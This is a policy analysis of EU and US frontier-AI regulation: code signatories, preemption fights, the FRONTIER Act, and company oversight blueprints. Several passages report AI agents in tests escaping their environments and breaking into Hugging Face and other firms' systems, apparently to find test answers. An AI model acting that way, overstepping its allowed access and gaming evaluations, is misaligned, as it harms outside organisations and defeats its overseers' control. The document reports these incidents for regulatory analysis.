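The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories of the whole code. OpenAI called the code a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before signing that the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, while Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

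xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety, but it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, Outlook Business reported. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those two subjects.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta does not have to follow the code's methods, but it must still comply with the Act, as the other developers must.

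### The campaign for delay

A week before the code came out, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission declined at that stage. Mistral was among the companies that asked for a delay, but it later signed the code.

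Trade associations then pressed for a delay because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply did not yet exist. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards appeared. CCIA, the association that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, made a similar request. In a submission of 14 October, Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the whole Act and delete the rules on general-purpose models.

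On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that would postpone the high-risk rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the proposals with the industry's lobbying papers. It found that the delay matched industry requests, as did a plan to drop public registration for systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their makers judge not to be high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE and another association, Dot Europe, had both asked for the registration change. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the allegations, but none did, according to its *EU* page.

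European manufacturers and several governments also wanted simpler rules, so the match between the request and the proposal does not prove that one caused the other. The outcome also fell well short of what Meta wanted. The part of the package that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the high-risk rules, but enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, another unsigned paper in the German register, had also asked for a pause on the general-purpose model rules until at least August 2028.

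| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for new models; labelling of chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026 |
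| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

### Reporting incidents, and the first enforcement

Companies that sign the code accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They must make a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had written for themselves by mid-2025 dealt mainly with the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. They set no comparable deadlines for telling a regulator about an accident, and each company could rewrite its policy whenever it chose. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code, so signers mainly gave up the freedom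 to argue about how quickly they must report.

The duty became relevant on 9 July 2026, when an OpenAI agent in an internal test of hacking ability found a previously unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

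The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, reportedly because it found their voluntary accounts inadequate. It later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has not yet found a breach or imposed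 a fine over the incidents.

Any such case may depend on whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not cover the test phase but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree.

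### Whether the rules are workable

In its 2025 submission, Meta makes the fullest case against the rules on models. It argues that developers cannot measure training compute reliably, citing the 30 per cent margin of error that the AI Office's guidelines allow, and that efficient models such as China's DeepSeek R1 can match models trained with far more compute. It also says that a full audit of training data is impractical at scale, and objects that the Act relies on standard methods that do not yet exist. Its main argument is that risk comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than models.

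The measurement problem is smaller than Meta suggests. A 30 per cent error either way could put only models with a true training compute of about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations on the wrong side of the threshold. The point about efficiency is stronger, since it is a known weakness of compute thresholds, but it is a reason to add a capabilities test, not to abolish the rules. Companies could also fairly complain that the code, due by 2 May 2025, came out only about three weeks before the duties began, although the Commission then waited a year before enforcing them. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledged the troubled drafting but argued that the code could still help to shape AI governance worldwide.

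Meta also wrote that the systemic risks behind the rules had "not materialised". Nine months later, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the model in its own test environment and no customer had misused it, so a law that covered only how customers use AI would not have applied.

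## The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect American AI developers from state legislation. It was responding to the Trump administration's invitation to suggest ideas for an AI Action Plan. In the response, Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and warned that such a patchwork could undermine America's lead over China.

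Lehane proposed that companies that volunteered their models for federal testing should get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Testing would go through a single office overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said that companies taking part should not "have to go through the state stuff" and that it would be nowhere near as good as federal review.

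Federal testing would have had some value to the public. But companies would have escaped binding laws by joining a scheme that Lehane called "purely voluntary". The powers he listed for the new office did not include ordering changes to a model or stopping its release. He also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of federal laws, so this is an argument for lighter rules at every level.

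Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could preempt state laws. Within weeks Congress was considering one.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, would have barred states and cities from regulating AI models and systems for ten years without setting a federal safety standard in place of their rules. The trade group CCIA supported preemption in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and estimated that it was worth up to $269 billion to the federal budget. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It speaks for them collectively, so its papers are poor evidence of what any one company wanted.

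On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats the vote as a clear rejection but also sees the debate as evidence of lasting pressure to move authority to the federal government.

That autumn, supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. S&P Global (2025) reported that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a moratorium, and CCIA more than doubled its estimate to $600 billion. The attempt failed in December, when House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

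Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI's footnote supports him on that point. But the administration could still sue and pressure states, and it did both.

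xAI went to court as well. The company and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law built around giving notice, which EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements. The suits' legal theories therefore remain untested.

In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, that would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 it told the leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, so the dispute evidently did him little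 harm with Republican voters.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, president of the tech trade group CCIA, welcomed the framework's urgency but added that an overly restrictive approach might invite a legal challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reported that House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills.

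### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered defenders of state AI laws new federal rules in exchange for a pause on some of those laws. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have suspended, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

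Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the three-year freeze on state laws would cover a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them.

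According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. OpenAI called the two lawmakers' work a productive step forward and said many of the provisions deserved support. In November, Anthropic's position on preemption depended on how strong the federal law would be.

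The draft lost most of its potential allies because of the freeze. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen both objected to it. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argued that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

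Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks on revisions and introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and control of their own purchasing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

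This was much narrower than the June freeze, though the new clause had no end date. The bill also had drafting problems. It did not define "new", so California could argue that SB 53, which was already in force, imposed nothing new. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a federally licensed assessor after the Commerce Department licensed the first one, but the preemption clause had no such delay. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

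Even so, the narrower clause won over several critics. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" and Calvin of Encode calling it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June, now backed it. The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted did not include CCIA or any frontier developer, but this is weak evidence of opposition because offices choose whom to quote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing.

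On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would replace the clause with floor preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### One audit rule under three kinds of law

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside assessor to audit it and report at least every six months. The wording of a federal override would matter for this duty if, for example, one state required a report every three months, another required only one a year, and a single report could meet both state and federal requirements.

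| State rule | Full preemption (July bill) | Floor preemption (November outline) | No preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report every three months | Void: two reports a year | Stands: four reports a year | Stands: four reports a year |
| A report once a year | Void: two reports a year | Void: two reports a year | Stands, but adds nothing: two reports a year |

A federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, just as having no preemption would. It overrides only weaker state laws, which would barely have affected the developer anyway. A company that wants one national rulebook therefore gains little from a floor, except where a weaker state law requires separate paperwork.

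Real laws are harder to rank by how protective they are. A state might require reports every three months but let developers choose assessors in which they hold shares. That law would be stricter than the federal one on how often developers report but looser on assessors' independence, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. If courts decide, rulings could take years and differ between states. Even without a preemption clause, federal law overrides a state rule when a company cannot obey both, for example if the state banned the assessors that the Commerce Department had licensed.

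In the plan that California published on 18 November 2026, Newsom's advisers recommended independent testing at every stage of a model's life, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI with shrinking human involvement), according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked the testing requirement, because outside evaluation is one of its three subjects. The shutdown power and the cap do not clearly fall under any of the three, so they might have survived even the stronger form of preemption. However, a developer could have argued that they conflicted with the bill's federal emergency powers.

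### OpenAI's reverse federalism

After Congress twice refused to block state laws, OpenAI began to support some of them. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism" because the states act first, whereas Congress usually sets a national rule and the states fill in the gaps. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wants large states to pass matching laws, which would create a national standard in practice. Congress could then adopt that standard with few changes.

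Lehane said the state laws should all require developers to publish a safety framework with their risk assessments, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. He wanted states to do little more than this. He warned against "policy creep" and "mission creep", and argued that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews of models.

The strategy has an advantage over a moratorium. If several large states already have nearly the same law, members of Congress from those states can vote for a federal version without weakening protections at home. Companies would also have some experience complying with it. But the strategy works only if no state goes further than the last, and Illinois, with OpenAI's support, had already gone further than New York by requiring audits.

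In March 2025, OpenAI wanted voluntary testing and relief from state rules. By July 2026 it wanted federal law to require audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protections. It no longer asked for participating companies to be exempt from the states' frontier laws, and Lehane did not mention preemption by name.

OpenAI's main aim seems to have stayed much the same. In both years it wanted one national standard for frontier safety, with federal experts doing the testing and states staying out of national security. Lehane still invited states to experiment, but in areas "beyond frontier safety", such as education and the protection of children. If OpenAI had come to value stricter state rules for their own sake, it would have had less reason to treat variation among them as "chaos". By Lehane's July criteria, California's plan for shutdown orders and caps on research would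 be mission creep. OpenAI's response to a federal minimum standard that let states keep such rules would be a better test of its aims than its support for laws it had helped to shape.

### What a patchwork costs

The industry argues for a single standard mainly on grounds of cost. If states define AI differently or set conflicting requirements, a company may need a separate version of its product for each state, or may withdraw from some. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues that differing state laws delay new products, shrink the market for them and raise insurance costs. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports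 that he thought small businesses would suffer most.

CCIA's $600 billion figure has two parts. The smaller is a $39 billion saving on federal contracts over ten years. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. CCIA put the productivity gain from using AI at 15 per cent and assumed that uniform rules would increase its use by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of 3 per cent, or $39 billion.

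The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, which is about $660 billion in that year. It assumed the gain would build gradually from 2026 and the government would collect its usual 17.3 per cent of it in tax. The extra revenue grows from $8 billion in the first year to $114 billion in the last.

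This calculation attributes to preemption everything that AI is forecast to add to the economy. It would be right only if AI added nothing for ten years without preemption. CCIA's estimate for federal contracts assumes a far smaller effect, a 20 per cent increase in use. If the economic gain rose by the same proportion, the extra tax would be about $112 billion, and the total about $151 billion instead of $600 billion. CCIA offers no measurement to support the 20 per cent assumption. Its May 2025 estimate used a different growth forecast and came to $269 billion, which suggests how much the result depends on the inputs.

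CCIA also cited 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025. These figures came from a database whose last listed update was 10 July, before California and New York enacted their frontier safety laws. They are therefore evidence of a patchwork in other areas of AI law, most of which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would leave alone. The differences between the two states' frontier laws are easier for developers to handle. For example, a company can meet both states' deadlines for reporting an incident by keeping to the shorter one.

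State lawmakers reply that the alternative to their laws has usually been no law at all. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a response to two supporters of preemption, argues that the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws is false because almost no lasting federal AI law exists. It also argues that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has kept catching up. The point about costs is fair for the largest developers but does not address Schruers's concern about small firms.

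Fiefia, who debated Schruers in December, thought states should keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His view on this division is closer to OpenAI's than his opposition to broad preemption might suggest. He objected to a three-year freeze because he thought AI changes so quickly that new risks could appear while states were unable to respond.

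### After the midterms

The elections of November 2026 made broad preemption much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. In September, Obernolte had still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours California's plan, reported in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that people in Washington considered preemption "basically off the table" for the weeks before the new Congress meets.

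A strong federal floor would also face obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In the Senate, that is 67 votes if every senator votes, 11 more than the Democrats will have. Nobody on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

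The states are likely to move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. California's legislature returns on 7 December with Newsom's recommendations to consider, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill.

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, but the courts could still restrict them. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC responded that the agency has no power to preempt state law. The Justice Department's task force could also bring new cases against state laws.

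## Rival plans for federal oversight from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The dispute over preemption is about who may regulate frontier models, and it does not settle what a federal regulator would do. Between June and August 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic each published a position on that question, while executives at Microsoft and xAI gave theirs in interviews and posts.

By then the government had started to intervene without settled rules. On 1 June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models before release and expressly avoided licensing. Eleven days later the Commerce Department based its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on export-control law. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reported that officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners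 the government had vetted. The two companies went through different processes within weeks of each other, and the government published no standard for either.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI released its plan on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would make CAISI, the federal testing body, permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and would recommend changes, but its role would not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

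Congress would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline were 45 days and CAISI could test two models in that time. If three developers submitted models in the same week, the third model could be released untested. Some deadline is reasonable, since an overloaded agency could otherwise hold up a model for months without finding anything wrong with it. But OpenAI did not propose an extension for cases in which early tests found something alarming. It did ask Congress to fund CAISI, which would make missed deadlines less common.

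In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could revoke a developer's licence. OpenAI now argues that CAISI should take on new duties gradually, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Taking on duties gradually is a good argument for a small agency in 2026, but it only supports delaying a blocking power. OpenAI describes the lack of that power as CAISI's proper role, not as a first stage.

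Under the blueprint, large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and would face enforceable consequences for breaking their safety obligations. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Two months before the blueprint, WIRED reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers that published safety reports. Rejecting only "blanket" protection would still allow a conditional shield like the one in that bill.

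In June, OpenAI said Congress should preempt state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covered the same risks. OpenAI (2026) repeated the request the next day in a broader policy agenda. Lehane was less direct in July and did not mention preemption by name.

OpenAI's plan covers recursive self-improvement in the most detail. The company saw early signs of it in existing systems and thought it might become the defining safety problem of the coming decade. Testing before release does little about it, because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months without releasing it. OpenAI therefore wants additional checks that do not depend on a release. Developers above a capability threshold would share measurements of their progress with CAISI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine those measurements, each developer's security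 and its internal use of highly capable models. CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether to add safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that reliable measurements do not yet exist, and it names no level of progress at which a developer would have to pause.

Within weeks, the July break-in at Hugging Face revealed a gap in the blueprint. The blueprint would have required reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which would not clearly have covered the break-in because it happened during an internal test. By September Lehane wanted a legal duty, binding on OpenAI itself, to notify the victim promptly when a model in development or testing gets past another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems or data.

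In the same post, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. They would apply to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and depend on what their models could do. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that developers who could not both meet those standards and increase capabilities should put the standards first. He did not name a body to enforce them. In the meantime, OpenAI would apply its own policy to its models. The company addressed the subject again in a statement on 30 November.

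### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google would give most of this work to a new private body. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms with funding from those firms and supervision from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar arrangement for AI in the legal publication Lawfare. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted it in June under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO.

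Industry would fund the FARO, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google argues that the FARO could pay market salaries, which government agencies struggle to do, and that its staff could hold security clearances. Any company that had developed a frontier model would be a member. The FARO could initially define frontier models by the threshold of 10^26 operations, then switch to testing whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's proposed test does not cover loss of control, which OpenAI wants developers to test for.

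At first, developers would mostly vouch for themselves. Each would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and matching safeguards. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards. Once a year, an outside firm would carry out a "procedural" audit to check whether the developer had done what it promised. If a framework committed a developer to ten biological tests, the auditor would confirm that the developer ran ten, but would not judge whether ten were enough or whether the results should have stopped the release.

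California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the attestation and the audit are the main additions. Google would limit auditors to a predefined set of documents, let companies respond to the findings before the report became final, and have the report sent to the FARO in confidence. Google wants the confidentiality to protect security details and trade secrets, but a redacted public version, which SB 1047 would have required, could also protect them. Once technical standards existed, developers "could be required" to submit the models themselves to independent testing.

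An industry that funds its regulator and sits on its board could use that influence to capture it. Google's answer is that a federal agency would supervise the FARO, as one supervises FINRA. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can discipline one without losing much of its budget, whereas the FARO might have only half a dozen large members. Google also cites the American Medical Association as a precedent, but that is a voluntary association, and state boards license doctors.

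A different objection, from an article in Tech Policy Press, is that Google can influence which harms lawmakers take seriously by separating frontier AI, which would get a new regulator, from everyday AI, which would stay mostly under existing law. Google's paper does divide AI this way, but it also asks for some new rules on everyday AI. For example, federal law would ban gamified rewards in chatbots for minors and require watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own system.

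Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, soon went further than Google itself. His personal essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed a similar standards body. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

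Hassabis's plan therefore includes the blocking power that Google's paper does not spell out. The plan is weak evidence of what Google would accept, because he wrote it under his own name and three weeks later gave up the chief executive's job to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Semafor, *Google DeepMind boss steps down*, 2026). Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes anything like licensing, saw merit in it. Fortune (2026) also cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a body of this kind, with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

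### Meta's case against a fixed review

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. His essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that the safest course is to give everyone access to very capable AI, so that people and institutions can keep one another in check. If only one person had an AI that was expert at hacking, nobody's systems would be safe, but if everyone had one, defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses first.

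He proposes that developers lend the government engineers and give it intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could examine and use each model early, and fix vulnerable systems before the public got access. The government would not have to approve the release, and no fixed review period would follow. In *Manifesto Destiny*, Frazier (2026) contrasts this with federal screening that could last up to a month.

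Zuckerberg argues against such a delay because of competition with China. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, so holding back American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's leadership. If American developers are two months ahead and every release waits 30 days, their lead in publicly available models falls to one month. But it does not keep shrinking, because a developer can train its next model while officials review the last one. A foreign company that learns by copying released American models would also have to wait a month longer, and under Zuckerberg's plan the American government would already have the model. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps customers from a month's delay, but the threat to national security is harder to see.

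He also accepts that a developer with a longer lead might do better to spend more time on safety, so his disagreement with Hassabis is partly about who should decide when to wait.

The essay's argument is weaker on biology than on hacking. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. Meta notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Waiting for examples makes sense when the first few do little harm, but less sense for an engineered epidemic or a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Meta planned to release the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios. Zuckerberg does want tighter control of the physical production of dangerous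 materials, which would help regardless of which model an attacker used.

At Meta, the independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could be a real check on Zuckerberg, but he controls the company and is one of the shareholders who elect its directors. Frazier, who is sympathetic to Meta's support for open models, recalls that Facebook introduced user votes on its policies in 2009 and later dropped them, and that its Oversight Board has largely fallen short of expectations. The timing was also bad. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

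### What remains of Microsoft's licensing plan

Microsoft's 2023 plan had more detailed controls than any of these. In his Senate testimony that September, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's proposal for a licensing system under an independent body. He also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid, comparing them to the brakes that stop a lift when its cable fails. Regulators would decide which systems needed brakes, developers would build them in, and operators would test them regularly.

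Smith sounded less insistent on legislation in February 2026. He told a summit in India that companies did not need laws to do the right thing on matters such as child safety and the future of work, according to *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026). Those subjects are different from catastrophic risk, so he was not necessarily abandoning the 2023 plan.

By July, after the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith wanted more formal rules. He told Nolan that frontier models needed to be assessed before release and that the government had been right to act on Fable. But he said its only tool was export controls, and the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Microsoft also had a commercial interest in more formal rules. Smith said customers abroad would not buy American services unless they were confident of a continuous supply.

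In October Microsoft's president said that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk, which is also subject to inspection. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reported that he wanted global regulation, including an emergency brake. Știrile ProTV's *Șeful Microsoft, declarație surprinzătoare despre IA*, which draws on a BBC interview, reported that he also wanted companies to be legally required to report incidents and tell the people affected when a system went out of control. Under his proposal, governments would decide when independent experts must evaluate and approve a product before launch. He thought Britain could lead the effort, partly because of its AI Security Institute.

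The proposed brake remains in these interviews and now extends beyond infrastructure. The principle of approval before launch also remains, but without details of who would grant it or for which models. The licence for data centres and the checks on cloud customers, which would have applied to Microsoft's own cloud business, do not come up.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the argument Zuckerberg relies on. In September he said that companies should not use China "as the bogeyman" to avoid progress on safety, and that regulation "shouldn't have to slow us down", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*. He took a stricter position in an interview published around 1 December, saying that developers should not build a model they cannot align, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red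 line* (2026). A law enforcing this would slow some developers down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already given the administration's view in September, when he said that a company worried about its own technology "can just stop it".

### Musk's endorsements and xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's position has to be pieced together from short statements. He called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point, according to Fortune. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He had supported SB 1047 in 2024, but xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act.

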